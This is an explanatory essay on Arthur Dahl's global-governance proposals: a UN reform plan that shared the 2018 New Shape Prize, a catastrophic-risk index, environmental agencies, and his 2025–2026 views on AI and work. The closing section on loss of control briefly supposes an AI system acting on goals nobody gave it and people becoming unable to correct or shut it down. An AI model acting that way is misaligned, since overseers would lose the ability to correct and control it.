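The Swedish investor Laszlo Szombatfalvy set up the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012. It is concerned with global catastrophic risks, which are threats that could gravely harm people across the world. In November 2016 it offered five million dollars for new models of international decision-making. The foundation's *Re-Shape Global Cooperation to Tackle Risks to Humanity, Foundation Urges* (2016) said that a model had to be able to handle climate change, other major environmental damage, violent conflict and extreme poverty, and stressed that the foundation did not want a separate solution to each. Entries could run to 9,250 words and, under the rules, the best would receive at least a million dollars, as WNYC's *Win $1 Million For Your Bright Idea To Fix The World* (2017) reported.

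The foundation received 2,702 entries from 122 countries and invited 14 finalists to Stockholm. On 29 May 2018 it gave three of them 600,000 dollars each. Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for a world parliament, pointed out that the foundation had originally announced a total of five million. One award went to Dahl, Groff and Lopez-Claros. The others went to Natalie Samarasinghe, who wanted to open existing UN bodies to businesses, charities and young people, and to Soushiant Zanganehpour, who proposed that citizens deliberate with the help of technology.

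The proposal by Dahl and his colleagues was a joint winner of the New Shape Prize. The three awards were equal, and the Global Challenges Foundation's *New Shape Prize Library* lists the winners without ranking them, although the International Environment Forum's *New Shape Forum, Stockholm* says the proposal "came in first".

Cambridge University Press published the book in January 2020 and made it free to read online. Its 22 chapters cover the UN's main organs, then finance, the environment, migration, corruption and education. The three authors share credit for the whole book and do not say who wrote which chapter. Their preface mentions their "different economic, legal, and environmental perspectives", but it would be guesswork to credit Groff with the chapters on courts, Lopez-Claros with those on finance and Dahl with those on the environment.

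### A parliament, dues, a court and a council

The shortest account of the plan is *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2019), a paper that came between the prize and the book and has the same title as the book. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff start from the Security Council, the only UN body that can make legally binding decisions and authorise force. Any of its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can block it with a veto. They want to move power to a reformed General Assembly, which would pass binding laws on peace, security and the global environment. Countries' votes there would have different weights, whereas today they all count equally. Since this would take years, they also propose steps that governments could take sooner.

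The World Parliamentary Assembly is one of the earlier steps because it does not require a change to the UN Charter. It would debate and make recommendations but not legislate. The General Assembly could create it by a two-thirds vote, or some 30 countries could start it by treaty. National parliaments would choose the first members, and voters would eventually elect them, as happened with the European Parliament.

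The assembly would have 579 seats. A country's share of them is the average of three figures: its share of the world's population, its share of the world's income, and 1/193, because the UN has 193 members. As 579 is three times 193, the formula comes down to this:

*seats = 193 × (population share + income share) + 1*

In 2017 China had about 18.5 percent of the world's people and 15 percent of its income. That gives 193 × (0.185 + 0.15) + 1, or 65.7, which rounds to 66 seats. With similar rounded figures, the three countries with the most seats come out like this:

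| | Share of population | Share of income | Seats | People per seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 18.5% | 15% | 66 | 21 million |
| United States | 4.3% | 24% | 56 | 6 million |
| India | 17.8% | 3% | 41 | 33 million |

The seats add up to 163, the total that Lopez-Claros and colleagues give for these three countries. Tuvalu, with only about 11,000 people, would still get one seat. Small countries always gain from a minimum of this kind, and the European Parliament has one too. The income share is harder to justify, because an Indian member would represent more than five times as many people as an American one in a chamber meant to represent people as well as governments. A similar formula makes more sense for the General Assembly, where Lopez-Claros and colleagues want votes to reflect how much influence countries have.

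**UN dues** would be 0.1 percent of each country's national income. The UN now calculates them on a complicated scale with floors, ceilings and discounts, and many countries pay less than five cents per inhabitant a year. World income was $79.8 trillion in 2017, so the new rate would have raised $79.8 billion. Lopez-Claros and colleagues call this five times the regular budget, but that is correct only if "regular budget" means all compulsory contributions, including those for peacekeeping. Those contributions came to $14.5 billion in 2015, when the UN's total revenue, including voluntary contributions, was $48 billion.

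The change would not require a Charter amendment, but rich countries would have to pay large sums. With 24 percent of world income, the United States would owe about 19 billion dollars a year, more than all members paid in compulsory contributions in 2015. The authors expect the biggest payers to accept this in return for more votes.

From 2024 they wanted to add a tax of 0.05 percent on currency trades. Traders exchange more than five trillion dollars a day, so the tax would bring in about 2.5 billion a day, or 600 billion a year. This assumes people would trade as much as before, although one of the usual arguments for such a tax is that it discourages some trades.

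The International Court of Justice settles legal disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Dahl and his co-authors want to make that jurisdiction compulsory for all UN members and oblige them to comply with the court's decisions. Judges would serve a single nine-year term, so that none would have to please governments to win re-election. A separate commission would offer mediation, and its results would bind only those who agreed to them.

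Disarmament depends on the court because a state that fears its neighbours will not give up its weapons unless it has another reliable way to settle disputes with them. Under the plan, all countries would disarm in stages of three to five years until they had only what they needed for internal security. Meanwhile, the UN would build up an International Peace Force stronger than any national army, which would be ready for operations after about five years and reach full strength after ten.

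**The Executive Council** would replace the Security Council and also manage the rest of the UN's work. The United States, China, India, Russia and the European Union would have one seat each. The other 161 countries would form regional groups and share 19 seats, an average of eight or nine countries to a seat. An important decision would need three things:

- the votes of 16 of the 24 members
- a majority of the eight members with the largest populations
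- a majority of the other sixteen

No country could block a decision alone, but any four of the eight most populous members could do so together. This replaces the individual veto with a collective one that the largest members could use fairly easily. The paper gives each seat the combined voting weight of the governments behind it but then counts representatives, and it does not explain how to reconcile the two.

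### Why would anyone give up a veto?

The obvious objection is that the permanent members will refuse. An amendment to the Charter needs the support of two-thirds of UN members and ratification by all five permanent members, so any one of the five can block the abolition of its veto. Britain and France would have lost more than the veto, because both were in the European Union when the paper appeared and would have had to share its seat with 26 other countries.

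Lopez-Claros and colleagues expect this resistance, and one of their two answers is that permanent members have ratified amendments before. The five did ratify the amendment that enlarged the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen in 1965, but it did not change the veto, so it is weak evidence that they would give the veto up.

Their other answer is for governments to write a new charter for a successor organisation and adopt it by a process in which nobody has a veto. They admit that this would be difficult without any of the permanent members, but think it might be enough to isolate one or two, who would then agree to negotiate. They think a severe crisis might have the same effect. They point out that most states have gone ahead without the great powers before, in setting up the International Criminal Court and adopting the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

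These precedents support some of the proposals much more than others. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined the ban. An advisory parliament could do useful work without Russia or the United States, but a council meant to oversee world disarmament could not, since the most heavily armed states would be outside it. The authors write that the major military powers have no desire to disarm and that it may take "a major military incident" to change this.

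Governments created the UN during a world war to replace the League of Nations. The great powers led the negotiations and insisted on the veto. In their preface, Lopez-Claros and colleagues explain that the founders weakened the Charter to secure the support of the Soviet Union and the US Senate. Another catastrophe might make governments more willing to replace the UN, but the strongest surviving powers would probably insist on their own terms again.

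### What others made of the book

The front of the book carries eight endorsements. They count for less than independent reviews, because publishers print only comments that help to sell a book. The authors also thank seven of the eight endorsers in their acknowledgements. One of the seven, Maria Ivanova, a professor of global governance at the University of Massachusetts Boston, calls the book a blueprint. She also chaired the jury that gave its authors the prize. The jury's decision is better evidence that the ideas stood out, since it had thousands of others to choose from. But the prize was for a promising model, and it does not show that governments would adopt one.

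Some of the praise is guarded. Donald Steinberg, a former US ambassador, expects that readers may not agree with every recommendation. Richard Cooper, a Harvard economist, finds the aims desirable but "not yet feasible in a world of nationalistic states". He adds that political leaders eventually die, and that the authors take comfort from young people's greater awareness of global problems. The authors know that reform can take a long time. Their preface pays tribute to Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, two American lawyers who published a detailed plan for rebuilding the UN in the late 1950s. Many policymakers admired the plan, but the reforms never happened.

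## What has he written since 2020 on catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence?

Dahl lists nearly a hundred publications between 2021 and 2025, most of them short posts for the International Environment Forum and the Global Governance Forum. The longer ones cover which countries a catastrophe would hurt most and what institutions could protect the global environment. He took up artificial intelligence late and has discussed it only in one essay, some remarks at a webinar, and a few lines in earlier joint work.

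Dahl's tone has become more urgent. In *We Must Face the Risks to Our Future Now*, Dahl and Lopez-Claros (2023) see parallels between the present and the years before the Second World War, and argue that the world now also faces climate change, other ecological catastrophes and "digital risks".

### Ranking countries by risk

In 2022 Dahl, Lopez-Claros and John Miller published the first Global Catastrophic Risk Index, which scored 118 countries on 85 indicators. *Analyst John Miller Co-Authors Global Governance Forum's Inaugural Global Catastrophic Risk Index* (2022), from Kobre & Kim, the law firm where Miller was an analyst, confirms that all three wrote the index. A second edition covers 163 countries and 109 indicators, according to the Global Governance Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Index*. Dahl does not list this edition among his publications, so he deserves credit for the original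 design but not necessarily for the later results.

The new edition sorts its indicators into eight groups, which it calls pillars. Health is a separate pillar for the first time, because of COVID-19, and the last pillar now includes technology. The forum illustrates most of them by comparing two countries:

| Pillar | One of the forum's comparisons |
|---|---|
| Governance | Haiti's gang violence, Barbados's stable institutions |
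| Health and human security | Doctors per 10,000 people: Bolivia 13, Uruguay 46 |
| Economic stability | Venezuela's hyperinflation, Chile's stable prices |
| Gender inequality | Women's share of seats in parliament: Rwanda 61%, Nigeria 4% |
| Environment | Deaths from air pollution per 100,000 people: Thailand 46, Philippines 203 |
| Education and skills | Primary school enrolment: Niger 65%, Botswana 94% |
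| Business environment | Score for settling commercial disputes: Bangladesh 56, Singapore 87 |
| Outside pressures (population, technology, defence) | People with internet access: Morocco 88%, Pakistan 21% |

An index of this kind usually converts every indicator to a common scale, averages the indicators within each pillar, and then combines the pillars. Haiti ranks among the five countries most at risk, with Yemen, Afghanistan, South Sudan and Sudan. The forum attributes Haiti's position largely to its government's failure, which has led to violence, economic collapse and hunger, and left 5.5 million people in need of assistance. The five countries least at risk are Norway, Denmark, Sweden, Switzerland and Iceland.

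Neither list is surprising, as the forum more or less admits. The middle of the ranking is more interesting, but it depends heavily on the weight of each pillar, which the forum's summary does not give. Suppose one country scores 80 for governance risk and 30 for environmental risk, and another scores 50 and 65. With equal weights, the second country is riskier, by 57.5 to 55. If governance counts for 60 percent, the first is riskier, by 60 to 56.

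The paired comparisons also prove less than the forum suggests. It presents Haiti and Barbados as otherwise similar, but Barbados is far richer and has a small fraction of Haiti's population. Rwanda and Nigeria differ in size, history and dependence on oil as well as in the number of women in parliament. Such pairs can suggest an explanation to test across many countries, but they can't show that one factor made the difference.

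The bigger difficulty is that the name doesn't match what the index measures. The index measures how badly a country is likely to cope with a shock, which is useful to an aid agency or a finance ministry, but not how likely a global catastrophe is or who might cause one. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021) describes a model in which a war with 4,000 nuclear weapons cools the planet by eight degrees for four or five years. Farming would be extremely difficult, and most of the survivors would probably starve. Good government would not save Norway's harvest. The United States and Russia, which own most of the warheads, are also much better placed than Haiti to prevent such a war.

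Dahl and his co-authors know that risks cross borders, and the forum treats this as the index's founding principle. But a table of countries shows this poorly because each country gets its own score and the connections between countries are mostly lost. The index is a better argument for helping fragile states than for the global institutions its authors want.

### Who would decide about the global environment?

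The case for those institutions begins with the plan that won the 2018 prize. Besides the reformed General Assembly and Executive Council, Lopez-Claros and colleagues wanted scientific bodies modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose experts review the research on climate and whose member governments endorse the summary. In outline, the system would work like this:

1. Scientists determine a planetary limit, such as the highest safe concentration of greenhouse gases.
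2. Governments negotiate each country's share of what the limit allows.
3. The General Assembly turns the result into binding law.
4. The Executive Council, with an office for environmental security, sees that countries carry it out.

The second step is much harder than the first. Lopez-Claros and colleagues write that only objective science is a sufficient basis for sharing the burden, but a scientific limit on total emissions doesn't determine how to divide them. Suppose the limit is 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for eight billion people. Equal shares would be 2.5 tonnes each, so a country of 50 million would get 125 million tonnes. If that country now produces 2 percent of the world's emissions and every country cuts by the same proportion, it would get 400 million. Both rules meet the same limit, and the choice between them is about fairness.

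In 2021 Dahl and Sylvia Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen made a narrower proposal in *Towards a Global Environment Agency*, a 77-page report for the Climate Governance Commission, which the Global Challenges Foundation supports. The foundation put the proposed agency on the programme of its Stockholm forum that October and describes it as having a mandate to make independent decisions. UNEP has much less freedom, since governments set its programme and each environmental treaty has its own conference of member states. Dahl had also learned at Earthwatch how little UNEP could do when other UN agencies preferred to act on their own.

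Independence matters most when a decision is unwelcome. An agency that finds a country over its limit has to be able to publish the finding without first asking that country's government. It would still need someone else to act on the finding. The International Atomic Energy Agency has this problem with nuclear weapons. It checks whether states are complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but enforcement is up to the Security Council, and North Korea has continued to produce weapons despite sanctions.

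Dahl returned to the subject in a volume edited by Lopez-Claros and the international lawyer Richard Falk. His chapter is titled "Towards Effective Multilevel Environmental and Sustainability Governance for Shared Ecological Risks", according to the International Environment Forum's *Environmental and Sustainability Governance* (2024). The title resembles that of the 2021 report but adds the word "multilevel". Multilevel governance divides responsibility among local, national, regional and global authorities, so that a town deals with its own waste and a global body with the atmosphere. According to the Global Governance Forum's *Global Governance and International Cooperation*, the book's editors hoped that the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024 would commit governments to a conference on revising the UN Charter before 2030.

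In September 2024, days before the summit, the forum published its own draft, *A Second United Nations Charter*, written by a team of experts. Lopez-Claros and Miller (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, explain that the draft was meant to identify changes that would make the UN "a credible instrument of binding international cooperation". Dahl lists it among works that he wrote or made major contributions to, but doesn't claim any part as his own.

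The draft relies on Article 109 of the present Charter, which allows two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council to call a review conference. No country can veto that decision, so negotiations can begin over a great power's objections. However, the permanent members all have to ratify the result, so any one of them can still block it.

Dahl's most recent proposal is an Earth System Council, which he called for in a post in February 2024 and again in July 2025, in *Governing the Planet: Why We Need an Earth System Council Now*. The name comes from earth system science, which studies the air, oceans, ice, land and living things as parts of one system. Governments negotiate about climate, biodiversity and the ozone layer under separate treaties, though a decision about one can affect the others. For example, a government might meet its climate target by planting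 fast-growing trees on grassland, but destroy habitat it has agreed to protect under another treaty. A council responsible for the whole system could weigh such choices together.

Each of these proposals has a different weakness. An agency has expertise and staff, but governments may ignore it. A council gives governments one place to make decisions, but they can just as easily use it to block them. A new charter could give both bodies legal powers, but it is by far the hardest to get. The proposals could fit together, with the agency advising the council and the charter establishing both. But most of the difficulty is in persuading governments to hand over authority, and dividing the work better among the new bodies does not make that easier.

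### Holding governments to what they have signed

In 2025, Dahl and Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen published two papers on holding governments accountable for promises they have already made. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, published *Options for Strengthening Accountability Mechanisms in Global Environmental Governance*. "Turning Words into Action", in the journal *Global Governance*, discusses how to design such mechanisms for environmental treaties. Dahl and Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen had been working on this question since their 2017 article on the Paris Agreement.

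An accountability mechanism needs a clear promise from a government, a report on what the government has done, someone to check the report, and a consequence if the government falls short. Environmental treaties tend to be weakest on consequences. Lopez-Claros and colleagues had already criticized the Paris Agreement and the Convention on Biological Diversity, which almost every country has accepted, for this in 2019.

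Tougher penalties may not help, because a state can usually leave a treaty. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that preceded the Paris Agreement, when its emissions were far above its target and it faced having to buy credits to cover the excess. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has done better with money to help poorer countries comply and the threat of losing privileges under the treaty. This suggests that penalties work best when a government benefits from staying in the treaty.

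This is the most practical of Dahl's proposals since 2020. Governments would only have to let others check whether they are doing what they promised, without amending the UN Charter or creating a body that could make laws binding on them. It is also the most limited proposal, because a review cannot strengthen a weak promise.

### Artificial intelligence as a question of ownership

AI appears twice in the 2019 paper by Lopez-Claros and colleagues. They propose a UN Office of Technology Assessment that would report on dangers from AI, geoengineering, genetic modification and other new technologies that might need global regulation. They also warn that new technology may produce new weapons of mass destruction, including "killer robots" and cyberwarfare using powerful AI, and want binding international law to control them.

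The office would advise rather than regulate, and would report to the General Assembly and the Executive Council. A second office would judge proposals by ethical principles and speak for future generations. Part of this no longer looks far-fetched, because by July 2026 the UN had a panel on AI. The panel warned that the technology was advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it.

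Dahl gives his own views on AI most fully in a short essay, *A better future for Artificial Intelligence* (Dahl, 2025). He accepts that AI is good at finding patterns in large amounts of data, such as medical images and environmental measurements. He objects, partly on practical grounds, that companies train their systems on other people's data, perhaps violating their privacy and reproducing their prejudices. He adds that the algorithms are opaque, data centres use a lot of energy, and no moral responsibility lies behind the results.

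But the essay is mainly about work. Dahl reasons that if the purpose of an economy is profit, replacing people with cheaper machines makes sense, and a few companies will own the machines. He thinks the purpose of work is instead to develop a person's character and let them contribute to society. Everyone should therefore have a right to meaningful employment, and the wealth that machines create should be shared. He supports this with remarks attributed to 'Abdu'l-Bahá, then head of the Bahá'í Faith, in 1907. According to these remarks, labour-saving machines will shorten the working day to eight hours, then six, five, three and even less, once financiers no longer keep the profits.

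There is some tension between a right to employment and a three-hour day, though Dahl could answer that people would spend their free time on other useful work. He does not explain how to get there, and he does not discuss a tax on AI companies, public ownership or a guaranteed income. This is odd, because his proposals for the UN include tax rates and a formula for seats. His description of the market is also a little loose. "A few rich companies" is fair, but "monopoly" is not, because several companies compete to build the leading systems and some let anyone download theirs.

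He returned to the subject on 9 July 2026 at a webinar of the G20 Interfaith Forum, a network of religious organisations. Wadsworth (2026), in *AI and the Planet*, reports that he asked whether private profit or the public good should drive the development of AI. He had asked a similar question about information in a 2018 talk. He warned that AI strengthens social media designed to be addictive, and so gives its owners more power to manipulate beliefs and emotions. He also feared that competing companies would build more data centres than needed and leave behind electronic waste that the world could not handle.

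Dahl saw benefits in the technology. He said that satellites now reveal more about the Earth than he could learn by visiting reefs sixty years ago, and that AI can get far more out of the images. He called for stronger global governance, whereas another speaker, the economic critic David Korten, called for a moratorium on new AI infrastructure. Dahl doubted that better information would be enough, because governments have already signed many environmental agreements without finding the political will to act on them. His years at Earthwatch are fairly good evidence for this view.

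### Can AI produce anything new?

In the 2025 essay, Dahl wrote that in AI "there is no new creativity, only reflecting what is already known", a claim that has not held up. He made a similar point at the webinar, saying, in Wadsworth's paraphrase, that generative AI draws on what people have already learned and has no access to future wisdom.

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A computer checked the proof, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. The proof solves half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical questions; the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late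 November. Nobody had known how to prove the first half before, so the system cannot have been repeating a known answer.

A second result from the same month conflicts even more with Dahl's view. Computer scientists had based many theorems on the exponential time hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, writes that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reports that its model found the core of the method with no human input. A machine that could only reflect existing expert opinion would more likely have repeated the hypothesis than refuted it.

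Dahl could reply that these systems learned their mathematics from people, and they did. The committee that examined the Yang–Mills proof complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). But human mathematicians also learn from their predecessors, and we still call their theorems new. The proof also weakens Dahl's complaint about opacity, though only in mathematics. People may not know how a model arrived at a proof, but they can check every line of it, which they cannot do for a decision to refuse someone a loan.

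AI's ability to prove theorems doesn't affect his claims about ethics and purpose. A system can prove something about physics without being responsible for how anyone uses it. Dahl told the webinar that AI could learn to recite prayers but "has no soul", a religious belief that mathematical ability neither supports nor undermines. Whether companies should develop AI for profit is a political question, and it arguably becomes more pressing as the systems become more capable.

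### Loss of control

Much of the debate about catastrophic risk from AI concerns loss of control, in which people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down, and alignment, the task of getting a system to pursue the goals that people intend. Dahl discusses neither problem in his essay on work or in his reported remarks. He does not appear to have written about them elsewhere, since the essay is the only work in his bibliography up to December 2025 whose title mentions AI. The danger he describes there from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of what people can, is that it will make much of humanity "redundant" as workers.

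In the essay, Dahl does imagine terrible outcomes, such as a dictatorship using AI to control or even exterminate people. Both the essay and the webinar compare AI with nuclear technology, which produced both power stations and bombs. In each case, though, a person or a company decides what the technology is used for. Dahl regards AI as a tool, and if he is right, the main questions are who owns it and who governs it. The argument about loss of control starts from the possibility that a capable enough system will act on goals nobody gave it, in which case changing the owner would not remove the danger.

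His colleagues have come closer than he has to treating AI as a catastrophic risk. The Global Challenges Foundation included it among ten such risks in 2021, and Lopez-Claros and Miller warned in January 2026 that AI-enabled cyberattacks could interfere with old systems for controlling nuclear weapons and start a war by mistake. The technology office that Dahl helped propose in 2019 could also have studied loss of control over AI, since its task was to look for new dangers of any kind.
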